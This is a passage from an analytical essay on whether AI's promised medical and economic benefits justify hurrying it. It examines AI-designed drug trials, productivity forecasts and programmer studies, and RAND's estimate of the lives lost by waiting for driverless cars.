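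Only the last row fits within Amodei's five to ten years. It roughly matches his assumptions that a drug could go through the whole process in about a year and that researchers would need "a few tries". At the present length of cancer trials, three tries in a row would take 32 years.

Amodei argues that trials could be much shorter if drugs worked better. Most new drugs barely work, and it takes a very large trial to distinguish a small benefit from chance. As a rule, if the benefit is twice as large, a trial needs only a quarter as many patients. Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works, and he cites the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which won approval in nine months. The argument works well for infections and other conditions where a benefit shows up quickly. It works less well for slow diseases, and worst for ageing, which Amodei concedes "plays out over decades". He hopes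 researchers will find reliable biological signs of ageing, so that a trial would not have to wait for people to grow old.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

The most widely cited count of results comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 compounds with Phase I results succeeded (87 per cent), but only four of the ten with Phase II results did. *Redefining drug discovery* gives the usual Phase I success rate as 40 to 65 per cent.

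AI may be improving the molecules without improving the choice of targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase I mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how the body absorbs it. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* attributes a less flattering explanation for the Phase I results to Bender and colleagues: AI companies mostly work on familiar targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

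The samples are too small to be conclusive. If four out of ten drugs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" for anything from a little computer assistance to a fully automated search, and that they report many of the results themselves.

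Sources also disagree about whether 40 per cent is better than usual. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path* treats it as ordinary for Phase II, while the financial data firm PitchBook, in the BioSpace article, compares it with an industry average of 29 per cent and finds an advantage. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer figure of 45 per cent and compares it with the same 29 per cent average.

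*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a fairer comparison. The IQVIA Institute, a research group within a company that runs clinical trials, compared AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same size. Over the latest three years, 75 per cent of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, a much higher rate than for the other programmes. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs had reached the end of Phase III to compare.

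This is encouraging for AI, because if it had only pushed weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II, and they didn't. A Phase I success rate of 75 per cent, instead of 40 to 65, would lead to between 1.2 and 1.9 times as many approvals if the later phases went no worse than usual. The top of that range is close to the doubling in the worked example. But the sample was small, and success rates across the whole industry did not change. Development also slowed in 2025, matching the longest times of the past decade. Roland attributes this to longer trials, in which recruiting patients was a critical factor, and longer gaps between trials.

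### The drugs closest to approval

Rentosertib is the best test so far of whether AI can both choose a drug's target and design the molecule, because Insilico used AI for both. It is being developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that Insilico went from target to candidate in only 18 months. A randomised Phase IIa trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, then tested the drug on 71 patients at 21 sites in China. According to DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*, by the end of the trial patients on the highest dose could exhale an average of 98.4 millilitres more air in one breath, while those on a placebo could exhale 20.3 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but the 71 patients were split between a placebo and several doses, so each group was small, and many drugs that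 look good at this stage later fail.

The follow-up trial began in September 2026. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) describes a double-blind Phase III trial with 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites, which Insilico expects to run until the end of 2029. This trial alone will therefore last longer than the time AI saved on discovery. Each patient takes the drug for only 52 weeks, so about two of the three and a quarter years go to other work, such as recruitment and analysis. AI or better administration could shorten that work, which supports Amodei's view that trials could be much faster. The trial would still take at least a year, though, which was his figure for the entire process.

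Another drug, zasocitinib, is closer to approval. It is a daily pill for psoriasis from the Japanese company Takeda, and BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI. Its two main Phase III trials enrolled 1,801 patients, and about 70 per cent of those who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. In a separate trial against Sotyktu, an existing pill, more than 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over two and a half times the rate for Sotyktu. In September 2026 Takeda announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had agreed to review the drug, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027.

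Zasocitinib shows that an AI-designed molecule can succeed in large trials and even beat a rival drug. However, both drugs block the same protein, TYK2, so AI did not have to discover that doing so helps patients. Zasocitinib also mostly improves quality of life, whereas the case for rushing to superintelligence rests on saving lives.

Singh wrote in February 2026 that the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. The zasocitinib decision was due in 2027 and the rentosertib trial was due to run to 2029, so neither drug was on course for approval by the end of 2026. Other candidates have already failed. The journal review *AI in Drug Discovery* lists a Recursion drug that showed limited efficacy and an Exscientia programme that the company stopped after discouraging data from a competitor. Such failures are by themselves weak evidence about AI, since most drug candidates fail however they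 are discovered.

The promise of a century of medical progress in a decade can be compared with a smaller one from Isomorphic Labs, that its drugs would soon enter human trials. In July 2025 its president, Colin Murdoch, said the company was "getting very close", as The Decoder's *Isomorphic Labs prepares for its first human trials* reported. In August 2026, The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* noted that no human had yet received any of its drugs and that the company expected its first trial by the end of the year. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and said it was still moving its first programmes towards trials. By then it had raised at least $7.7 billion, according to BioSpace's *Summit's rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight*. A delay of a year or so is normal in drug development and doesn't mean that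 the drugs are bad. But starting a trial is the step a company controls most, and Isomorphic had money, talent and Nobel-winning technology, so forecasts for steps that depend on patients and regulators should have a wider margin of error.

### The enzyme dispute

Amodei's argument is mainly about basic discoveries, which drug trials test only indirectly. His company, Anthropic, has offered more direct evidence. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced on 23 September 2026 that its AI model Claude had found a new biological system with only high-level direction from scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 copies of Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look,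 a job that Anthropic said would take an expert weeks or months. One copy found a CRISPR-like arrangement, a string of short DNA repeats beside two genes, in viruses that infect bacteria.

Biologists already knew about the enzyme, but the repeats and a second protein that nobody had described were new, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*. Anthropic doesn't know what the system does, and no outside scientists had reviewed the results when it announced them. On the same day, Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might lead to a new way of editing genes. Feng Zhang, a co-inventor of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in comments Anthropic released.

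Within a week, The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported an objection from Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, who said that his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the group's work. If Claude drew on that research, it spent part of the 21 hours repeating work that people had already done. If it didn't, it matched a team of specialists in less than a day without their help, which would support Amodei's case.

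Even then, AI might not have brought the discovery much sooner. The Copenhagen group was already working on the system, and Amodei himself said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a similar one. The harm from delaying AI depends on how much later people would have made a discovery without it, which here may be months. Turning the discovery into a medicine could take far longer, as it did with CRISPR. Amodei would reply that this step also depends on insight and that AI could shorten it too, but nobody has yet shown that with this enzyme.

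### Whether more research means more progress

Producing findings faster may not speed up progress. *Could AI slow science?*, an essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, describes a "production-progress paradox": scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet by the available measures progress has stayed constant or slowed. The essay compares AI to extra lanes on a motorway where a toll booth is causing the queue.

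Several studies suggest that scientific progress has not kept pace with the growth of science. Park and colleagues found that the number of breakthroughs has stayed roughly constant while papers and patents have multiplied. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades, the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, even though science had far more people and money by then. Bloom and colleagues found that each researcher produces less progress than before, including in medicine, where they measured progress by life expectancy.

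None of these measures is very good. Park and colleagues relied on citation patterns, which change over time, and their method rates AlphaFold as not disruptive, even though the protein-structure system won Hassabis a Nobel Prize. AI Snake Oil acknowledges these weaknesses and accepts that total progress is harder to judge than progress per researcher, where the decline seems clear.

Amodei and the essay agree that a few breakthroughs matter more than thousands of ordinary papers, but they disagree about what would produce more breakthroughs. The number of researchers has grown enormously without a matching rise in breakthroughs, which counts against Amodei's claim that many more researchers would make ten times as many breakthroughs. He could answer that he means exceptional researchers, who are still rare, and that adding millions of AI systems at that level would be different from adding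 more scientists of ordinary ability. There is no historical evidence to settle this, because nobody has ever been able to multiply the best scientists.

For medicines, the bottleneck is easier to find. Companies can now design drug candidates faster than before, but development as a whole is getting slower. KSL cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that AI spending goes mostly to designing molecules, where the technology works best, and less to the trials that delay drugs.

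### Using AI to improve trials

AI might also ease the bottleneck of clinical trials. The start-up BioinvestGPT simulates trials on virtual patients, and in July 2026 it gave Reuters its predictions for several real trials before the results came out. KSL reports that it had got five out of six right by October. It predicted that a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy would bring no significant benefit. The drug missed its goal, and Novartis's shares fell 11 per cent.

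The method got five of six predictions right, only one more than a person would have got by predicting disappointment every time, since four of the six drugs failed or gave weak results. The method would still be valuable if it kept working over dozens of trials. A company that could drop most of its failures before testing them on people would raise its success rate. In the worked example, raising that rate saves the most time when success is rare.

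City News Service quotes Michael Levitt, who won the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, as saying that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but none of patients. He added that he wouldn't be surprised if Phase III trial results became predictable within five years.

Regulators are changing too, though slowly. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies. In autumn 2026, US health officials announced measures to speed up trials, and one official told Reuters that the programme could open a path for predictive AI. These measures could help patients regardless of how powerful AI becomes, because faster recruitment and shorter gaps between trials would speed up the arrival of medicines designed by humans as well as those designed by AI. They would also not add to catastrophe risk.

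### The chance and the timing of the benefit

The best-supported claim is that AI designs safer molecules faster. That alone could bring useful medicines, and the first may win approval in 2027. There is much less evidence that AI can find the right targets. The main test is the rentosertib trial, which will not finish before the end of 2029. Even if it succeeds, one success would not establish the general success rate. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher success rate because too few had completed late-stage trials.

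A century of progress in a decade would also require AI to raise the rate of major discoveries about tenfold and trials to become several times shorter. The enzyme is at best an early hint of faster discovery, and trials are currently getting longer. If trials still took today's average time, a cancer drug that entered them on the day powerful AI arrived would finish almost 11 years later. Powerful AI might bring about both changes, but the trial record gives no basis for treating the five-to-ten-year timetable as the likely outcome.

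Drug companies already protect themselves against this kind of uncertainty. Singh reports that in several AI partnerships with headline values above $5 billion, they paid only 2 per cent of the total in advance, with the rest depending on results. This suggests that they prefer to pay for medicines once they have them, not that they put the chance of success at 2 per cent.

The smaller and later benefit matters in Bostrom's model. A lifespan of 150 would give the average person alive today about 120 more years, compared with the 1,400 that Bostrom assumes. The table below shows the results of using 120 years in his formulas. It assumes that the system starts with a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, that this risk falls by a tenth each year, and that future time is discounted at 3 per cent a year.

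| Medical benefit of a safe launch | Best delay before launch |
|---|---|
| 1,400 more years, starting at once | 2.6 years |
| 120 more years, starting at once | 6.2 years |
| 120 more years, starting after 10.8 years of trials | 10.5 years |
| The same, with an even chance that the treatments ever work | 16 years |

A superintelligence might do better than the system Amodei describes. He thinks people who live to 150 might survive long enough to benefit from further advances, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it. No trial has begun to test these possibilities. Slow trials cast doubt only on AI's benefits, since they delay cures without making a dangerous AI system any safer. For someone who gives less weight to later benefits, the record of slow medical trials is therefore a reason to accept a longer wait for AI.

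## Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity and what has been measured

AI's promised medical benefits take years to test, but firms already use AI for ordinary work, so economists can start comparing forecasts of faster growth with results. The forecasts range from a gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to an economy ten times its expected size. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show large gains on individual tasks and much smaller gains in finished products. Most of those gains come from models that already exist, which people could keep using if developers slowed down.

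### The forecasts in one unit

In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade after most firms had adopted it. In June 2024 its economist Joseph Briggs gave a lower figure, a total gain of about 9 per cent over the next ten years. In August 2025 the bank expected a gain of about 15 per cent once firms had fully adopted the technology. That is close to its first estimate, but the bank set no date for it.

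In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7 per cent over ten years. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu examined whether AI that could replace people in most kinds of work would speed up economic growth about tenfold, to some 30 per cent a year. They found this plausible but did not think the evidence justified high confidence.

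| Forecast | Extra growth a year | Output after ten years, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 points | 0.7% higher |
| Goldman Sachs (2024) | 0.9 points | 9% higher |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 points | 16% higher |
| Explosive growth | 27 points | ten times as large |

The rows measure slightly different things. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and equipment. His estimate for GDP is a little higher, at around 1 per cent. The Goldman Sachs figures are for output per hour of work. The last row assumes 3 per cent growth without AI, and its ten-year period begins only when AI can replace most human labour.

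The argument for expecting explosive growth from AI starts with the shortage of workers. An economy can build machines quickly but can't quickly raise more people to run them, so each extra machine eventually adds less output. If AI can do the work, the economy can spend its output on computers that act as additional workers. These computers produce more output, which pays for more computers, and they also do research that makes every worker more productive. Growth then keeps speeding up until something else, such as energy, runs short or governments restrict it. In 2025 Erdil, Besiroglu and several colleagues turned this reasoning into a simulation model called GATE.

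### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu's estimate is the product of four numbers:

- AI could affect 19.9 per cent of the economy's tasks.
- Within ten years, firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those.
- AI would cut the labour cost of the automated tasks by 27 per cent.
- Labour accounts for 57 per cent of what those tasks cost.

The product of 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 is 0.007, or 0.7 per cent. The first two numbers multiply to 4.6 per cent, the estimated share of tasks that AI takes over, and the last two to about 15 per cent, the estimated cost saving on each of those tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), which reuses the method in a study of translators, traces it to Hulten's theorem, under which a small saving on one task raises the productivity of the whole economy in proportion to the task's share of total costs.

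The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, and the 27 per cent is the average from two early experiments, one with call-centre workers and one with people doing writing tasks. Acemoglu suspected that even 0.7 per cent was too high, because such tasks are relatively easy for AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that in the 2025 published version of his paper, Acemoglu still finds modest gains, for the same reasons.

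Most of his disagreement with Goldman Sachs is about how many tasks AI will take over. The bank expects AI to automate about a quarter of all work, compared with his 4.6 per cent. Using the bank's figure in his multiplication, with the other inputs unchanged, raises the result from 0.7 to 3.8 per cent. That is a fivefold increase, while the bank's own result of 9 per cent is thirteen times his.

A larger saving on each task would raise productivity by less than *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) forecast. This follow-up study of consultants, data analysts and managers projected that better models would make such workers 175.1 per cent more productive. It used that figure in place of a 27 per cent saving on each task and arrived at a gain of about 20 per cent over ten years. But it left out the estimate that only 23 per cent of the tasks AI can do are worth automating, and including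 it lowers the gain to 4.6 per cent. It also treated the rise in productivity as the saving on each task, which is smaller. Someone who gets through 175 per cent more work in an hour spends 64 per cent less time on each task. With both corrections, the gain is 1.7 per cent.

Even if AI did the work on 4.6 per cent of tasks at no cost, Acemoglu's method would give a gain of only 2.6 per cent. But the share of tasks depends on the savings, because cheaper and better AI makes more tasks worth automating. There is some evidence that the share will grow. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) asked workers to judge AI's performance on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own jobs. In over 17,000 evaluations, performance was already high and was improving across a wide range of tasks at once. But the evaluations do not cover checking the results and fitting them into the rest of a firm's work,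 which the firm still has to do.

### What studies of programmers found

AI's effects on productivity should be easiest to see in programming, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. The best-known experiment found that AI slowed programmers down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. According to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted programming, the programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer.

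METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first experiment describes holding back tasks for the same reason, so that experiment may have overstated the slowdown.

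People's own estimates are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the display hardly matters to the project. Even the value estimates may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew how badly people had misjudged their speed in the first experiment, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

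*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked such gains across a mid-sized software firm, using the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year. (A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for review before it joins the main program.) Among developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, 2.09 times the earlier level.

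That rise includes the effects of everything else that changed at the firm. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in other developers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI give average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, with wide uncertainty. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

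The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. But conditions at the firm were unusually good. It had a lot of new code and put no limit on spending on AI tools. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in new code and by 12 per cent in older code, where the gain could have been due to chance. He and his colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. The gains were also expensive. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

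Pull requests are only an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through to the release of finished software. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

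| Stage of production | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. Most had more new apps from mid-2025 onwards, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. A growing share of the apps had almost no users. These apps may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them, and the data do not show which.

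### Why gains shrink on the way to a finished product

Writing code faster does little good if nobody has time to check it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The company kept up mainly by having software do the reviewing. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and approved many of those without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but code can become harder to maintain long before anyone has to reverse it.

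Economists call such a slow step a weak link. Its effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next.

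To see what this implies, let A be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into checking and releasing it. Suppose both start at 1 and matter equally. Final output is then

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling the amount of code raises final output by 21 per cent, and tripling it raises output by 24 per cent. Even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. Faster checking would help much more. If AI also doubled what people could check and release, the upper limit would rise from 26 to 152 per cent.

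The main economic objection to explosive growth is that whole economies also have weak links, tasks that improve slowly and hold back the rest. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Jones and Tonetti in which this happens even though AI can automate both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument depends on AI taking over nearly all of these tasks. Small gains in final output today do not rule out explosive growth, because removing the last few bottlenecks could raise output far more than speeding up the easy steps did.

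### Profits and national statistics

People also report gains from AI for themselves more often than for their companies. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Eighty per cent said that AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent credited it with any increase in their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. The share who attributed at least 5 per cent of profit to AI and called its effect significant was also about the same as in 2025, at about 6 per cent.

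These answers are opinions rather than financial accounts, and people who answer a survey on AI may not represent firms in general. Profit can also understate AI's benefits, since competition may lead firms to pass savings on to customers. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with AI. Those programs would never appear in an app store, so the marketplace figures may leave them out.

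American productivity has grown faster since late 2019, averaging 2.2 per cent a year compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour outside farming grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent for that quarter alone, but single quarters are volatile.

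AI probably does not explain most of this improvement. The faster period began three years before ChatGPT was released. Growth also fell from 3.2 per cent in 2024 to 2.3 per cent in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, although more firms were using AI in 2025. An effect as small as the one Acemoglu predicts would not be visible in these data. When the Bureau published the latest figures, it raised its estimate for the previous quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent, a revision ten times as large as the extra annual growth he predicts. The extra 1.5 points a year that Goldman Sachs forecast would be much easier to see and has not appeared, but the bank expected it only after most firms had adopted AI.

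### Why the measurements may be too low

One explanation for weak early figures is the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described in 2021. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to retrain people and reorganise work, and official statistics count the hours this takes but not most of what it creates. Suppose five of a firm's 100 workers spend a year redesigning its operations around AI. Output falls from 100 units to 95, so the firm seems 5 per cent less productive, even though it has built something valuable. If the new system later raises output to 110, measured productivity rises 16 per cent from its low point. Plotted over time, the dip and the rise look like a J.

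Computers followed a similar path from the 1970s to the 1990s, when firms gained from them only after reorganising. The software company's experience also fits. Output per developer rose by about 12 per cent after they adopted AI and had doubled after nine months, though the more productive developers may also have used AI more. In McKinsey's survey, the firms with the largest gains were more likely to have redesigned their work. But a flat start doesn't by itself support optimistic forecasts, because a disappointing technology would produce one too. The J-curve argument becomes convincing only if the firms that reorganised first pull ahead, and the share of high performers in McKinsey's survey has not grown.

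Official statistics also miss benefits that people don't pay for. GDP counts what buyers spend, so a free answer from a chatbot adds almost nothing to it, however useful it is. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI was worth about $97 billion a year to American users beyond what they paid. That is roughly 0.3 per cent of American GDP, or nearly half of the gain that Acemoglu expects after ten years, so the omission matters if his forecast is right but is trivial compared with the larger forecasts. Demirer and colleagues considered whether new apps might bring a similar hidden benefit by suiting people's tastes better, but found little support for this because few people used the apps.

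The most persuasive reply is that much of the evidence comes from older AI. Six of the 14 studies in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) tested GitHub Copilot, which began as an autocomplete tool. METR's two experiments suggest that AI went from slowing work down to speeding it up within about a year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how long engineers working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex would have needed to do the same work without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, they did more than 24 hours' worth of such work on 8 per cent of their working days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these figures as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built different things.

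Newer tools help more, but they still increase work on individual tasks more than they increase finished products. Autocomplete raised commits by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent. Adding agents brought the total increases to 180 per cent for commits and 30 per cent for releases. Forecasters who update an old forecast with the latest results for individual tasks can therefore expect only part of the improvement to reach customers.

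### Existing benefits and additional ones

If developers paused work on stronger models, firms could keep using existing models and learning to use them better. The pause would delay only the additional benefit from stronger models.

Suppose existing models would raise output by 5 per cent as firms adopt them over ten years, and stronger models would add another 5 per cent over the same period. Delaying the use of both by a year would lose a total of 10 per cent of one year's output, while delaying only the stronger models would lose 5 per cent. Counting both gains as lost in a pause that affects only stronger models would therefore double the estimated loss.

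Most of the studies above measured tools that people could keep using during a pause, and the J-curve implies that the benefits of those tools would continue to grow as firms reorganised. He and his colleagues tried to separate the effect of practice from the effect of three new models released during their study, but could not. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, a month without a new model, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real dates.

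Demirer and colleagues come closer to measuring the additional benefit because they compare generations of tools. Autocomplete raised releases by 10 per cent, and agents that work alongside the programmer raised them by another 20. Those two steps account for the entire 30 per cent, so agents that work alone seem to have added almost nothing to finished software so far, although they raised commits. That may be because they were so new. Workers in METR's survey were more hopeful. They expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable as it would be without AI by March 2027, up from 2 times in March 2026. Even if they are right, that 25 per cent increase includes what they would gain from another year's practice with the tools they already had.

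The forecasts also differ in the size of the additional benefit. Acemoglu's 27 per cent saving comes from experiments with models that existed by 2023, so a pause would leave most of his predicted gain in place. Even if a pause delayed the whole gain by a year, output ten years from now would be only 0.07 per cent lower. For the 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast, the equivalent loss is about 1.5 per cent. Explosive growth requires AI that does not yet exist, so all of it is an additional benefit. If the boom began a year late, output would be about 21 per cent lower at any date during it.

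Someone who expects explosive growth therefore has a strong economic reason to oppose delay. But AI that powerful is also likely to be the most dangerous kind, as Jones observed, so doubt about whether anyone can build it lowers both the expected benefits and the expected dangers. Doubt about how quickly firms will reorganise, or whether customers will want what AI helps to produce, mostly lowers the expected benefits alone.

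The distinction between existing and additional benefits holds only if a slowdown doesn't affect the use of current models. Rules that also restricted their use would take away benefits people already have. A pause could also discourage investment in the data centres that run current models, or it could free up computing power now used to train new models and make existing ones cheaper to use.

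## Driverless cars and the estimated cost of waiting for them

In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, estimated how many lives the United States would lose by keeping driverless cars off the road until they were almost perfect. Enough time has passed to compare their estimate with what has happened. Driverless taxis now crash much less often than human drivers, but they cover only about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive.

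### RAND's estimate

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared letting the public use driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

Kalra and Groves compared early release with waiting under 500 sets of assumptions. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports that early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the short term, early release led to fewer deaths in nearly every case. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in many cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

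A summary for general readers, RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), gives two of the scenarios in detail.

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than human drivers | nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | about 90% safer by 2035 | little left to gain |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
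| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting 20 years therefore costs 520,000 lives, or 26,000 for each year of delay.

Driverless cars prevent roughly D × s × q deaths a year, where D is the annual number of deaths without them, s is their share of all miles driven and q is the proportion by which they reduce deaths per mile. With D at 37,000, cars that drive 1 per cent of miles and are 10 per cent safer prevent 37 deaths a year. Cars that drive 80 per cent of miles and are 90 per cent safer prevent almost 27,000. Nearly all the benefit comes decades after launch, and early release saves lives mainly by making that benefit arrive sooner.

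### What the estimate takes for granted

RAND's calculation starts with a car that is already safer than a human driver and assumes that people will eventually use it for most of their travel. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that their model does not predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve. Users enter their own assumptions, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. If driverless cars eventually account for 8 per cent of miles instead of 80, both totals in the table fall by about nine-tenths, and the number of lives lost by waiting falls from 520,000 to about 52,000.

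The agreement across so many scenarios is weaker evidence than it seems, because if every car on sale is safer than the driver it replaces, releasing it can hardly increase deaths unless people also travel much more. For driverless cars, the risk of catastrophe that waiting removes, r in the formula that compares speed with delay, is close to zero. Doubt about the benefits then reduces the expected harm from waiting but never makes waiting the better choice. This result doesn't apply to superintelligence, because launching it might kill everyone.

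Waiting could still save more lives if early release turned the public against the cars. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could "grind the industry to a halt", and thought the best standard probably lay somewhere between slightly safer and nearly perfect. On the figures from the two scenarios, early release would save 1.1 million lives if there was no backlash, but none if a backlash kept driverless cars off the road until 2070. Assuming that waiting removed any risk of a backlash, it would be better only if early release had more than a 47 per cent chance of causing one.

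Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, when RAND published the report. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

### When people expected the cars

RAND assumed a 2020 launch date as an example, not a forecast, though it would have seemed reasonable at the time. Groves said the industry was "quite confident" of building cars safer than the average driver, and RAND's summary cited an estimate that the market would reach $42 billion by 2025. But Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety officials, called RAND's analysis "deeply speculative" (Mozes, 2017, *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*).

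| Expectation in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| California might allow tests with nobody on board from June 2018 | Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco begins in 2022, with 70,000 miles |
| Americans can buy a driverless car in 2020 (RAND's scenario) | Waymo opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix and drove 74,000 miles there that year |
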